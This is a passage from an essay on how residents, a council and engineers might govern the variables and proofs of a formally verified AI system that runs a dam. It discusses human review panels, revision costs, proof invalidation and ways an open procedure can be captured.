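A human panel is much better suited to slow harms than to fast ones. The wetland takes 20 days to dry out, so an objection in the first week still leaves time to save it. A flood may come within minutes of being noticed, so the villagers need the formal rule for floods. A panel can also protect things that nobody knows how to formalise, like the gatherings. But if the panel hears the same objection every month, the company should have to treat it as a request for a new variable, so that residents don't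 have to watch every plan.

### Which proofs a change reopens

Defenders of a fixed vocabulary can object that every change threatens proofs people already rely on. This matters more for long-lived proofs, such as those showing that the backup controller is safe or that a simplified model of the river is sound. It matters little for the dam's daily plans, because the guardian system requires a new proof for each plan anyway.

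How many proofs someone has to redo depends on what the proofs assume. Suppose the dam relies on 200 proved statements, and 30 of them depend on how water flows past the lower village. If the new model shows that the wetland soaks up floodwater, someone has to check those 30 again, but the incremental checking that ARIA wants would leave the other 170 alone. Some of the 30 may turn out to be false, and the company would have good reason to welcome that discovery because it had been relying on them.

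The company can reduce the cost of changes by grouping them. If each revision of the model costs €60,000 to test and approve, handling one request a month costs €720,000 a year, while a single annual revision costs €60,000. A request would then wait six months on average, which is too long for a wetland that dries out in 20 days, so the panel would need to protect the wetland in the meantime. Mushkani's atlas similarly has periodic releases, archived versions and a separate queue for proposals to change its categories. Every proof at the dam would also need a label showing which version of the model it refers to, or a regulator could mistake an old guarantee for a current one.

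### Capture and the design of the procedure

Open procedures also attract people with something to gain. If two or three votes could settle a proposal, as they often do on Wikidata, the dam company could send three employees to vote against including the wetland. A property developer could use AI to write a thousand plausible requests in an afternoon and hide the one that matters among them. The governor who wants to persecute a minority could ask for a religion variable and say he needs it to measure fairness.

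Some of these problems have ordinary remedies. Participants could be required to disclose their employers, and the regulator could give priority to requests signed by several households. Deleting a variable should generally be harder than adding one, because a deletion disables every rule that uses the variable, while an addition has no effect until someone writes a rule for it. Variables such as religion should instead be harder to add than to delete. The council could keep a short list of these and require a public vote before anyone adds one.

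Whoever writes these procedures gains some of the power they are meant to share. *Stakeholder Participation in AI* (2021) found that the people who owned participatory projects had "unparalleled authority" over how participation worked. Stakeholders did not discuss the design of the participatory process at an early stage in any of the 80 projects that Delgado and colleagues examined. At the dam, the engineers could invite everyone to a meeting and still control the result by holding it on a weekday morning in August, when the fishermen are out on the water.

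A procedure is much easier to judge than a world model, though. Most villagers can tell whether 60 days is a reasonable time to wait for an answer, even if they can't check the equations for the river. The elected council could write the procedure and change it by an ordinary vote. The engineers would still choose the first set of variables, but they would no longer decide who may challenge it.
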